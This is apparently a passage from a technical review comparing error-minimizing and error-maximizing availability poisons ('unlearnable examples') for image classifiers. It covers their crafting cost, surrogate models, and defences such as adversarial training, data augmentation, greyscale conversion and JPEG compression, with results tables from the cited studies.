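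On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, the order reversed, and the error-minimizing version took 2.5 hours while the error-maximizing one took 3.8. The number of passes over the data also explains this result. Wang and colleagues kept the same number of batches per round, so each error-minimizing round covered only half of the larger dataset, while the error-maximizing attack still took 250 steps on every image. The expected ratio of the two times is therefore 1.5, and the measured ratio is 1.52.

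*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports a far larger gap. On an RTX A6000, using the code published with each method, error-minimizing noise took 1,650 seconds (27.5 minutes) and the class-targeted error-maximizing poison took 40,140 seconds (about 11 hours), or 24 times as long. If a pass takes the same time for both methods, that ratio is too large for a single restart, because 290 passes would take only about 15 times as long as the error-minimizing loop even if that loop finished after one round of 20 passes. Eight restarts would fit much better. The error-maximizing poison would then take about 20 seconds per pass, and the error-minimizing noise would take about 84 passes, or four rounds.

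| Source | Error-minimizing (hours) | Error-maximizing (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* | 0.46 | 11.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, augmented versions | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Error-minimizing noise, as published, seems to take less compute to craft than error-maximizing noise, but minimizing the loss does not by itself make a method fast. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduces a variant that trains the surrogate adversarially. Each update to the noise then requires a separate attack on the surrogate, repeated for several random transformations of the image. This variant took 22.5 hours in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) and 15 and 50 hours in other papers, so the time for a single method can vary widely between laboratories.

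Hypocritical perturbations, which lower the loss against a fixed surrogate, are much faster to make. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, training the surrogate took 18.5 minutes and making the noise took 17.3. A poisoner who reuses the surrogate has to train it only once, which favours any method with a fixed surrogate if new images keep arriving.

For a data owner, the GPU time per image may matter more than the total. Fowl and colleagues' typical run takes 24 GPU-hours for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about 1.7 GPU-seconds per image, and those images are only 32 pixels wide. Taking fewer PGD steps saves time but weakens the poison.

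### What the poisoner must have

Fowl and colleagues need a model trained on clean data, but can then process images one at a time. On ImageNet they worked in batches of 25,000 to save memory, which had no effect on the noise. They argue that being able to process images separately makes their method more flexible than Huang and colleagues', which they say needs the entire training set at once. That requirement would be a problem for a social media company, which receives new photographs every day and so never has the entire set.

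This accurately describes the published algorithm for sample-wise noise, which keeps cycling through all the images until the surrogate fits them. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) raises the similar problem that existing attacks must regenerate the noise for the whole dataset when clean images are added. Its solution is to train a noise-generating network on part of the data, then apply it to the remaining images. PGD-250 doesn't have this problem, because its surrogate never changes.

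Class-wise error-minimizing noise doesn't have it either, because protecting a new dog photograph only requires adding the existing dog pattern to it.

Even sample-wise noise may be possible to craft without the whole dataset. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* treats the surrogate as a noise generator. After training the generator, the poisoner freezes it and adjusts each image's noise separately to lower the generator's loss. The images don't have to come from the generator's training set, although the noise might be weaker on new images.

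In one of several experiments with noise made on other data, Huang and colleagues made sample-wise noise for the ship images in CIFAR-10, then added the poisoned images to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The victim reached about 60% accuracy on clean ships early in training but had failed to learn the class by the end. The poisoner therefore doesn't need to know what else the victim will train on. But Huang and colleagues made the noise for these exact ship images, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can handle new images as they arrive.

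They also made class-wise noise on ImageNet and added it to CIFAR-10, matching classes by appearance, such as zebras to horses and oxen to deer. The accuracy of three victim architectures fell to around 10%, although the models learned some useful features in the first epoch. This shows that class-wise noise can come from another dataset. Random class-wise noise also ruins a victim's accuracy by the end of training, so the result doesn't show that the error-minimizing effect transfers too.

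The face recognition experiment is closer to a private individual's situation. Huang and colleagues protected 50 people in WebFace, a collection of face photographs, using a ResNet-18 surrogate and photographs of 100 people from another collection, CelebA. The victim model recognized the protected people in clean photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. A user with a modest set of other people's photographs could therefore make effective error-minimizing noise without seeing the rest of the victim's data.

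Fowl and colleagues repeated this experiment with their class-targeted poison at the same budget and reduced accuracy on the protected people to 8%. However, their surrogate was a face recognition model already trained on WebFace, the same dataset the victim used. The poisoners therefore had very different resources, since the error-maximizing poison came from a well-matched surrogate and the error-minimizing one was made using a small outside dataset.

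Fowl and colleagues' argument therefore applies to one published version of error-minimizing noise. Their own method needs a model trained on clean data, a requirement that may be harder for an individual to meet. They list this requirement as a limitation, saying it is reasonable for a social media company but less so for general use. They suggest that a surrogate trained on a different dataset might work, since adversarial examples often transfer between datasets, but they did not test this.

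### Which surrogates make good poisons

Fowl and colleagues made error-maximizing poisons with five surrogate architectures and trained five kinds of victim on each surrogate's poisons. They also tried an adversarially trained ResNet-18 surrogate. The table gives the victims' final accuracy in percent.

| Surrogate | VGG19 victim | ResNet-18 victim | GoogLeNet victim | DenseNet-121 victim | MobileNetV2 victim |
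|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
| VGG19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| ConvNet | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 85.58 | 81.79 | 80.99 | 80.39 | 77.70 |

Matching the surrogate's architecture to the victim's doesn't help. A VGG19 victim kept 20.88% accuracy when the surrogate was also a VGG19, but only 10.98% when it was a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 surrogate made the strongest poison for every victim, including MobileNetV2. This helps the poisoner, who doesn't know which architecture the victim will use.

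The gaps between ordinary surrogates may partly reflect luck, because untargeted poisons like these vary in strength from run to run. If Fowl and colleagues searched harder for a good ResNet-18 poison than for the others, the first row would overstate how well that architecture works as a surrogate.

In the last row, where the surrogate was adversarially trained, the victims still reached 78% to 86% accuracy, so the poison was nearly useless, and luck can't explain that result. Fowl and colleagues' explanation is that such a surrogate relies on patterns that small perturbations can't easily change, so an attack limited to 8/255 can't put a convincing "frog" pattern into a photograph of a cat. An ordinary surrogate also relies on non-robust features, which fit within that limit and which a new network can learn.

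Error-minimizing noise seems to lose less of its effect than error-maximizing noise when the surrogate is robust. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, the surrogate trains on images with both the protective noise and a fresh adversarial perturbation. When that perturbation was at most 1/255, the resulting noise reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 to 13.05%. At 4/255 the protection was weaker, with an accuracy of 27.09%, but this is still far below 81.79%.

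The two tests differ because this surrogate also keeps learning from the noise, while Fowl and colleagues' robust surrogate stays fixed. If the adversarial perturbation may be as large as the protective noise, the adversary can subtract the noise and restore the original image, so the noise cannot lower the surrogate's worst-case loss below its loss on the clean image. The method must therefore allow the protective noise to be larger than the adversarial perturbation.

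Huang and colleagues tested ordinary error-minimizing noise on different victims but always used a ResNet-18 surrogate. With sample-wise noise, a ResNet-50 victim reached 18.89% accuracy, a ResNet-18 19.93%, a DenseNet-121 20.25% and a VGG-11 29.00%. The noise transferred well to other architectures, though the VGG-11 was the most resistant. Class-wise noise reduced the accuracy of all four to between 13% and 17%. Without tests of other surrogates, these results can't show whether error-minimizing noise depends on the surrogate's architecture more or less than error-maximizing noise does.

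### A surrogate with no hidden layers

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (PIL) uses a linear classifier as its surrogate, a much simpler model than the surrogate in either founding paper. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values, and it reaches only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The poisoner first trains the linear classifier f on clean images for 30 iterations, then freezes it and takes 30 PGD-like steps on each image's noise to minimize

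$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(\delta_i),\,y_i\big) + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i-\delta_i),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term makes the classifier classify the noise alone as the image's true class. The second, a measure of distance between probability distributions, makes the classifier's prediction for $x_i-\delta_i$ close to uniform across all classes. The poisoner then releases $x_i-\delta_i$ with the correct label.

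The minus sign makes PIL hard to classify as error-minimizing or error-maximizing. In a linear model, the scores for $x_i-\delta_i$ equal the scores for the image minus the scores for the noise. Since the noise scores highly for the true class, subtracting it lowers the surrogate's score for that class. PIL minimizes a loss on the true label, but the released image resembles an error-maximizing poison made with a fixed surrogate. The victim model learns to associate the negative of a dog pattern with the label "dog", which doesn't help it classify clean photographs of dogs.

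Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 40.53 seconds on the A6000 used for the timings above, about 40 times faster than error-minimizing noise and almost 1,000 times faster than the error-maximizing poison. But synthetic noise that needs no surrogate takes only a few seconds.

PIL's speed did not make it weaker. With standard random crops and flips, a ResNet-18 victim reached 12.87% accuracy under PIL, compared with 24.82% under error-minimizing noise and 19.11% under the class-targeted error-maximizing poison. PIL also worked on the other architectures, where accuracy ranged from 14.05% for a MobileNetV2 to 20.32% for a ResNet-50.

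PIL's advantage over error-minimizing noise looks sound. In a separate rerun, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured 24.17% for error-minimizing noise on a ResNet-18, close to the figure in the PIL comparison. But it measured 11.21% for the error-maximizing poison, eight points lower than in the PIL comparison, and Fowl and colleagues originally reported 7.25% for the class-targeted version. PIL's apparent lead over error-maximizing poisons therefore probably reflects a weak reproduction of those poisons. Another table in the PIL paper also gives a different result for PIL itself, 15.98%, with the same noise settings and augmentation.

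In tests of the two terms, the first accounted for most of the poison's effect. Using it alone left the victim at 13.12% accuracy, while using only the second left it at 90.71%, about the same as training on clean data. The poison is still effective if the poisoner skips training the linear classifier, but it holds up less well when the victim uses heavier augmentation.

A good surrogate therefore doesn't have to be an accurate classifier. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 typically classifies about 80% of CIFAR-10 correctly, twice as many images as the linear model, but Fowl and colleagues got a useless poison from one. A good surrogate seems to be one that leads the poisoner to patterns that fit within the budget and that a new network will readily learn.

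The PIL paper proposes a more specific explanation, that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. It tests this with a one-step adversarial attack, which works best when a network's output changes in a nearly linear way. The test compares a model trained on a half-poisoned training set with one trained on clean images alone. At an attack budget of 1/255, the poisoned model lost 13.37 more points of accuracy than the clean model with error-minimizing noise, 25.44 more with error-maximizing noise and 16.40 more with PIL.

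All three poisons made the victim easier to attack, but this is only indirect evidence of linearity. A network that relies on non-robust features would also be more vulnerable to small perturbations, whether or not it had become more linear. This explanation fits the error-maximizing poison particularly well, since that poison adds such features by design and produced the largest drop.

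## Victims that use adversarial training

Adversarial training undoes most of the damage from both kinds of poison. Researchers developed the method, which perturbs the images anew at every training step, to make models hard to fool at test time. It also counters availability poisons because the poisoner moved each colour value by at most 8/255, so the original photograph lies within 8/255 of the released one. A model that classifies everything within that distance of the released photograph as a dog also classifies the original as a dog, whether the noise raised the loss or lowered it.

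Writing $x_i'$ for the released image, the victim solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le r} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The limit r is the adversarial training radius, and a radius of zero gives ordinary training. In practice, the victim approximates the inner maximum with a few PGD steps.

### The bound and its assumptions

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, made this argument formal. For any classifier f,

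$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}})$$

The left side is the average loss on clean images, and the right side is the average worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned images. Each clean image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, and averaging over all images gives the inequality. Adversarial training lowers the right side, which is an upper bound on the loss the victim cares about.

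The theorem requires every poisoned image to keep its correct label and to lie within ε of the original. The radius used in adversarial training must also be at least ε, because the clean image may otherwise fall outside the region searched. A larger radius keeps the guarantee but makes it looser. The theorem also treats the training set as a sample from a single distribution, which fits a victim who shuffles the images but not one who trains on them in an order that the poisoner can exploit.

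Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee concerns the whole distribution of images, while the victim has a finite training set, so low adversarial loss in training must carry over to new images for the guarantee to help. The upper bound on clean error can also be high. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at a radius of 8/255 on clean CIFAR-10 classified 82.17% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 50.63% after a 20-step PGD attack. If a model trained on poisoned data had the same worst-case accuracy, the bound would guarantee a clean test accuracy of only about 50%, so a poison could do considerable damage without contradicting the theorem.

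### Recovery at the full radius

In experiments, victims recover far more accuracy than the bound guarantees. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) tested both poisons under the same adversarial training, with three PGD steps per image and a radius of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on sample-wise error-minimizing data reached 24.56% accuracy with ordinary training and 85.64% with adversarial training. On class-targeted error-maximizing data, accuracy rose from 7.96% to 85.32%. Adversarial training on clean data gave 87.16%, so each poison lowered accuracy by less than two points. Class-wise error-minimizing noise had a similar effect, with accuracy at 85.56%.

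Both founding papers had already reported this weakness in their own poisons. Adversarial training restored the victim model's accuracy to about 85% in Huang and colleagues' paper and to 83.01% in Fowl and colleagues' paper.

Two other papers tested both loss directions at 8/255 with a ResNet-18:

| Source | Clean data (%) | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 87.16 | 85.64 | 85.32 |
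| Tao and colleagues | 85.18 | 86.74 | 84.18 |
| *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* | 82.17 | 83.67 | 77.35 |

Error-maximizing noise does more lasting damage than error-minimizing noise in every row, by 0.3 to 6.3 points. In two rows, error-minimizing data gives higher accuracy than clean data. The error-minimizing noise in the second row is the hypocritical kind, made with a surrogate that was already trained.

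For adversarial training to work, the victim has to search for the worst perturbation. When Tao and colleagues replaced the search with random noise of the same size, accuracy was 17.32% on their error-maximizing data and 63.36% on their error-minimizing data, both within about two points of ordinary training.

Adversarial training can also fail completely if the poison breaks the theorem's assumptions. One-pixel shortcut, a method from 2023, changes the same pixel in every image of a class, with no limit on the size of the change, so the clean image is far outside the radius. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, an adversarially trained victim reached only 11.77% accuracy.

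### Why opposite noise fails in different ways

Tao and colleagues also analysed a simplified, exactly solvable problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, whose average is y, and many weak features, each with average ηy for some small η. The poisoner may shift each weak feature by 2η. An error-maximizing shift moves its average from ηy to −ηy, and an error-minimizing shift moves it to 3ηy.

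The best classifier under ordinary training weights each feature by its average in the training data. The error-maximizing shift therefore makes the weak features count towards the wrong class on clean data. The error-minimizing shift leaves them counting towards the right class but gives them three times their proper weight, so their random variation can outweigh the strong feature. Both shifts raise the error on clean data, and Tao and colleagues prove that the error-maximizing one always raises it more.

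Suppose the victim trains adversarially with a radius of 2η. The inner maximization can push every feature 2η towards the wrong class, so the best linear classifier uses only the part of each feature's average that exceeds 2η. The error-maximizing poison reverses the weak features, leaving averages of size η, so the classifier ignores them. The error-minimizing poison strengthens them to 3η, so they keep 3η − 2η = η, the weight they would have had on clean data. This would explain why accuracy in the table is a little higher on error-minimizing data, although a deep network is much more complicated than a linear classifier.

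### Smaller radii separate the two poisons

A victim who doesn't know the poisoner's budget may choose too small a radius. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* covers this case, with noise of 8/255 and radii from zero to half that size. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Clean data (%) | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 |
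| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 |

When the victim uses adversarial training with a perturbation radius of 1/255, the error-maximizing poison has almost no effect, while error-minimizing noise still does serious damage. Their effects are equal only when the radius reaches about 4/255.

(The first row also identifies the error-maximizing poison in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, which reports exactly the same numbers. It is a weak re-implementation, made for *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, of Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted PGD-250.)

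The gap persists with stronger noise. When both poisons had a budget of 16/255 and the victim trained at 8/255, accuracy was 64.71% on error-minimizing data and 82.56% on error-maximizing data, compared with 84.79% on clean data. Huang and colleagues had found error-minimizing noise less durable. Their victim still reached 79% after they raised the noise to 24/255.

On CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with noise of 8/255, adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 was enough to bring victims of either poison within two points of clean training. The finding that error-minimizing noise is more durable therefore applies to CIFAR-10 at this budget, and may not hold for larger photographs.

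The difference may also have little to do with the loss direction. The error-minimizing noise came from a surrogate still in training, which by itself tends to make noise smoother. When Tao and colleagues used a finished surrogate for both directions, the best radius was about the same, roughly half the poisoner's budget. They measured noise by the total change to an image rather than the largest change to a pixel, and the best radius isn't necessarily the smallest one that works. Still, the result suggests the surrogate's training accounts for at least part of the difference.

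### Error-minimizing noise made for adversarial victims

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* extends the error-minimizing recipe to victims who train adversarially. Its starting point is that ordinary error-minimizing noise keeps the loss low only until the victim perturbs the image. As the radius grows, the training loss on poisoned images rises until it matches the loss on clean ones. The remedy is to look for noise that keeps the loss low even after the victim's perturbation:

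$$\min_\theta \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i^u\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty\le r}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^u+\delta_i^a),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i^u$ is the poisoner's noise and $\delta_i^a$ is the victim's simulated perturbation. The poisoner also averages over random crops and flips when crafting the noise. This step lowered the accuracy of a victim training at 4/255 from 89.41%, about what clean data would give, to 48.16%.

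The CIFAR-10 surrogate for this robust error-minimizing noise took 22.6 hours to train, compared with 0.4 hours for the ordinary version.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* shows that much of this computation is unnecessary. The robust method uses adversarial perturbations both when it updates the surrogate and when it updates the noise. Removing them from the surrogate's training made the noise ineffective, and the victim reached 88.28% accuracy. Removing them from the noise updates instead lowered the victim's accuracy from 46.72% to 37.90% and cut the crafting time from 22 hours to 6. The proposed explanation is that noise crafted only against worst-case perturbations overfits to them. The final method, stable error-minimizing noise, uses random perturbations in the noise updates, which lowered accuracy to 30.26% in the same 6 hours.

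So a robust surrogate is essential here, although it makes a poor error-maximizing poison.

In the main comparison, both methods used noise of 8/255. Victims that used adversarial training with a radius of 2/255 reached 25.41% accuracy on robust noise and 11.49% on stable noise. At a radius of 4/255, they reached 48.16% and 31.92%, respectively. The stable noise transferred unevenly to other architectures. At 4/255, a VGG-16 reached 44.37% and a DenseNet-121 reached 77.85%, only about five points below its accuracy on clean data.

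One test in the same paper suggests that adversarial training is less dependable on small datasets. The victim trained on 1,020 photographs of ten people's faces, at a radius of 4/255. Its test accuracy was 50.56% with clean data, 36.39% with error-maximizing data, 19.72% with ordinary error-minimizing data, and 11.11% with stable noise, which is close to chance. The test set had only 180 photographs, so these figures are imprecise, but the gaps are too large to be sampling error.

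In all of these tests the victim's radius was at most half the poisoner's budget. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained on robust error-minimizing data at a radius of 8/255 and reached 87.07% accuracy, almost the same as with clean data. They attribute the recovery to changed training settings and take it as a sign that such poisons are brittle. Their learning-rate schedule and number of PGD steps differed from the original test, but the radius is the most likely cause, since it now met the theorem's condition. Robust noise therefore works against a victim who underestimates the budget but can be defeated by one who matches it.

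### Attacks at equal budget and radius

Some poisons do harm even when the victim's training radius equals the poison's budget. One is the 2022 version of hypocritical perturbations in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, though it does a different kind of harm. This error-minimizing method now starts from a surrogate that the poisoner has briefly trained adversarially at 2/255.

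A victim trained on the result at 8/255 reached 88.07% on ordinary test images, six points more than with clean data. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. The simplified problem above predicts this outcome, because strengthened weak features remain after adversarial training. They help on ordinary images but are still easy for an attacker to reverse.

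The victim can respond with a larger radius. In theory, a radius of 2ε is always enough, because an attacked test image lies within ε of its clean original, which would lie within ε of a poisoned copy. In practice, a radius of 14/255 brought accuracy under AutoAttack back to 48.63% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.00%. Against such victims, hypocritical noise is counterproductive for a data owner who wants to make the images useless for ordinary classification.

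Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, lowered clean accuracy even when the poison budget equalled the victim's adversarial training radius. Their method perturbs each image to move its features in an adversarially trained surrogate model away from its own class's average or towards another class's average. This entangles the classes' features, leaving the victim less to learn from. With both the budget and the radius set to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 13.31 points, about as much as if the victim had thrown away 83% of the training data.

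Entangled features belong to neither of the two original families, but they are closer to error-maximizing poisons because they use an already trained surrogate and make images harder to classify correctly. The result is compatible with the theorem because the theorem's upper bound on clean error is so high. It also shows that the near-complete recovery from the two original poisons depends on those poisons and isn't guaranteed by the theorem alone.

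### Colour shifts beyond the budget

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of noise. The first is a class-targeted error-maximizing poison of 8/255, made with 30 PGD steps against five checkpoints of a ResNet-18. The second shifts the red, green and blue channels of every image in a class by fixed amounts, which the poisoner finds with a gradient-free search.

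A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on the combined poison reached 24.96% test accuracy, compared with 32.43% for stable noise and 59.12% for robust noise. The colour shift accounts for nearly all of the combined poison's advantage. In a separate test of the components, accuracy was 77.50% with the 8/255 noise alone, 28.96% with the colour shift alone, and 24.41% with both.

Three measures of visual similarity limit the colour shift, instead of the 8/255 bound. One of them penalizes the shift only when the typical change exceeds a tenth of the colour scale, or about 25/255. The other two may limit it sooner, but nothing keeps the clean image within the victim's radius, so the theorem doesn't apply. The comparison with poisons held to 8/255 is also unequal.

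The defence in this test was probably weaker than in the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues used the default settings from Tao and colleagues' code, and their victim reached only 69.72% accuracy on ordinary error-minimizing data. Accuracy was above 83% in all three papers with tests of such noise at a radius of 8/255. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the accuracies.

### What the defence costs the victim

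Most of the accuracy that an adversarially trained victim fails to recover is lost to the defence itself. In the matched test, adversarial training on clean data cost 7.2 points, and the poisons took less than two more. The cost is much higher on harder datasets. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* gives these accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on clean data:

| Radius | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet, 100 classes (%) |
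|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 76.27 | 80.66 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 71.90 | 76.20 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 64.50 | 66.62 |
| 8/255 | 84.79 | 58.27 | 53.12 |

Adversarial training also takes more compute than ordinary training. Each PGD step requires another gradient for every image, so training takes about four times as long with three steps and about eleven times as long with ten. A hundred epochs with three steps require 400 passes over the data, more than the estimated 290 that a poisoner needs for PGD-250 with one restart. Some image-processing defences need far less compute.

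A victim with some clean validation images can reduce the loss of accuracy by trying small radii first. On the ImageNet subset, adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 gives about 75% accuracy on data poisoned by either original method, about six points below ordinary training on clean data. Small radii fail against stable error-minimizing noise, which holds the same victim to 10.34% at 1/255 and 37.82% at 4/255. The victim would then need the full 8/255, where even clean data gives only 53.12%. A robust poison can therefore leave the victim more than 25 points below ordinary training on clean data, even when adversarial training removes the noise's effect entirely.

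## Victims that use data augmentation or image compression

Adversarial training reduces the victim's accuracy and requires extra compute, so researchers have looked for alternatives that destroy the noise. Many victims already use data augmentation to help the network generalize, but common augmentations recover little of the accuracy lost to either poison. Compressing the images recovers much more, though how much depends on the colour and texture of the noise.

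### Common augmentations

Each founding paper tested its own poison on ResNet-18 victims that used extra augmentation:

- Cutout blanks out a random square of each image.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion.
- Mixup blends two whole images, along with their labels.
- Fast AutoAugment applies a fixed policy of changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation, together with Cutout.
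- Gaussian smoothing blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours.

Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues measured these clean test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Victim's augmentation | Error-minimizing, sample-wise (%) | Error-minimizing, class-wise (%) | Error-maximizing, class-targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.93 | 16.42 | 7.25 |
| Cutout | 19.30 | 14.62 | 8.11 |
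| CutMix | 22.40 | 16.19 | 10.09 |
| Mixup | 58.51 | 17.63 | 15.86 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70 | 22.89 | – |
| Gaussian smoothing | – | – | 11.94 |

Cutout and CutMix changed accuracy by less than three percentage points for all three poisons. Mixup added almost 39 points on sample-wise error-minimizing data but fewer than nine on error-maximizing data. Fowl and colleagues also had the victim add random noise as large as the poison, which left accuracy at 6.55%. Clipping the training gradients and adding noise to them, a defence from privacy research, raised accuracy more than any augmentation they tried, but only to 24.61%.

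The class-wise column shows that the form of the noise also matters here. When Mixup blends a dog image with a ship image, it mixes their noise patterns in the same proportions as their labels, so class-wise noise still predicts the blended label. Sample-wise patterns vary from image to image, and blending probably makes them harder to recognize.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. They made two class-wise patterns for each class and randomly gave each image one of them. Without augmentation, the noise was still effective, keeping accuracy to 25.41%. Fast AutoAugment raised accuracy to 56.20%, compared with 22.89% when each class had a single pattern. Using more patterns per class makes the noise more like sample-wise noise, and even two made it much easier for augmentation to counter.

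The large Mixup gap between the two poisons mostly disappears when the victims train the same way. *APBench* used sample-wise noise for both and measured 31.14% for error-minimizing noise and 15.46% for class-targeted error-maximizing noise under Mixup, a gap of about 16 points, compared with 14.5 points without Mixup. Most of the 43-point difference between the founding papers therefore seems to come from their setups. For example, Huang and colleagues' learning rate fell smoothly from 0.025, while *APBench*'s default settings keep it at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs.

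### Noise crafted through augmentation

Of the two groups that introduced these poisons, only Fowl and colleagues augmented the images while crafting the noise, so their noise had to raise the loss even on augmented images. Error-maximizing noise might therefore withstand augmentation better because it was crafted with augmentation, rather than because it raises the loss.

Fowl and colleagues say that the poisoner didn't know about the augmentations in their defence tests, so the noise wasn't tuned specifically to Mixup or CutMix. But noise that survives one kind of distortion may survive others. Crafting the poison without augmentation made it only slightly weaker, but the victims in that comparison trained in the standard way, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the victim augments heavily.

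Using augmentation during crafting can make error-minimizing noise much more effective. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, one version of the robust noise had almost no effect without averaging over random crops and flips, but cut accuracy by more than 40 points with it. Those victims trained adversarially, so the effect on a victim who uses Mixup could be smaller.

A fair test would need four poisons, with each loss direction crafted once with augmentation and once without. All four would use the same surrogate architecture, form of noise and budget, and each would be tested on victims that use Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and blurring. No published experiment appears to have done this. Wang and colleagues come closest because they built the same strong augmentations into both recipes, but they did so to make the poisons work on victims that train with or without labels. *APBench* standardizes the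 victim's training but not how the poisons are crafted.

### Greyscale conversion and JPEG compression

*Image Shortcut Squeezing*, the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, showed that simple compression works far better than the common augmentations. The victim compresses every training image before using it, by converting it to greyscale, saving it as a low-quality JPEG or reducing the number of colour levels. The first two gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

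| Compression | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing, class-targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 93.01 | 9.11 |
| JPEG | 81.50 | 83.87 |

JPEG compression works against both poisons, while greyscale conversion undoes error-minimizing noise but has little effect on error-maximizing noise. The common summary, that greyscale undoes error-minimizing noise and JPEG undoes error-maximizing noise, is true but omits that JPEG also works against error-minimizing noise. A victim facing error-minimizing noise still has reason to prefer greyscale, because it recovers about 11 more points of accuracy than JPEG.

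*APBench* closely reproduced the pattern. After greyscale conversion, accuracy was 92.03% on error-minimizing data and 11.01% on error-maximizing data. After JPEG compression, it was 80.72% and 84.08%, respectively.

JPEG also removes some of the real image. *APBench* used a quality setting of 10 out of 100, and JPEG victims reached at most 85.44% accuracy on any of its nine poisons, compared with 94.32% for ordinary training on clean data. If that maximum is close to what JPEG allows on clean images, the compression itself lowers accuracy by about nine points. In that case, JPEG undoes nearly all the damage from error-maximizing noise but leaves a few points of damage from error-minimizing noise.

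Liu and colleagues attribute the split to colour and spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern changes from one pixel to the next. Error-minimizing noise consists of smooth patches that differ mainly in colour. Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value, so a patch that is slightly redder and slightly less green can vanish. Error-maximizing noise changes rapidly between neighbouring pixels and doesn't depend on colour in the same way, so much of it remains after the conversion.

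JPEG divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people notice them least, and this removes much of the error-maximizing noise. JPEG also stores colour less precisely than brightness, which probably helps explain why it also works against error-minimizing noise.

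### The surrogate's training explains the split

Liu and colleagues used surrogates from different epochs to show that the texture of the noise depends on how long the surrogate has trained. Whether greyscale or JPEG compression works better against a poison should therefore also depend on how long its surrogate has trained. Hypocritical perturbations can test this, because they lower the loss on the true label, like error-minimizing noise, but use a fully trained surrogate, like Fowl and colleagues' poison.

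In *APBench*, compression affected hypocritical noise much as it affected error-maximizing noise. From a starting accuracy of 70.38%, greyscale conversion lowered accuracy to 63.35% and JPEG raised it to 85.21%. This version of the poison was weak to begin with, so there was less damage to undo, but the result shows that greyscale conversion doesn't always remove loss-lowering noise.

DeepConfuse, a 2019 method, gives some evidence that greyscale conversion can weaken poisons designed to cause errors. It trains a noise-generating network on the record of a classifier's whole training run to make the resulting classifier fail. Greyscale conversion raised accuracy on this poison from 15.19% to 85.55%. DeepConfuse isn't an exact counterpart of Fowl and colleagues' poison, because it targets the classifier's errors on clean images, not its loss on the poisoned ones.

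If greyscale works against the poison, the victim learns something about the surrogate, but can't tell from this whether the noise raised or lowered the loss.

### Both poisons under the same defences

*APBench* tested both poisons at 8/255 on a ResNet-18, with a range of defences. Apart from adversarial training, the results were:

| Defence | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing (%) | Stronger poison |
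|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.78 | 6.27 | Error-maximizing |
| Cutout | 18.79 | 9.88 | Error-maximizing |
| CutMix | 22.28 | 14.21 | Error-maximizing |
| Mixup | 31.14 | 15.46 | Error-maximizing |
| Gaussian smoothing | 14.71 | 7.88 | Error-maximizing |
| Greyscale | 92.03 | 11.01 | Error-maximizing |
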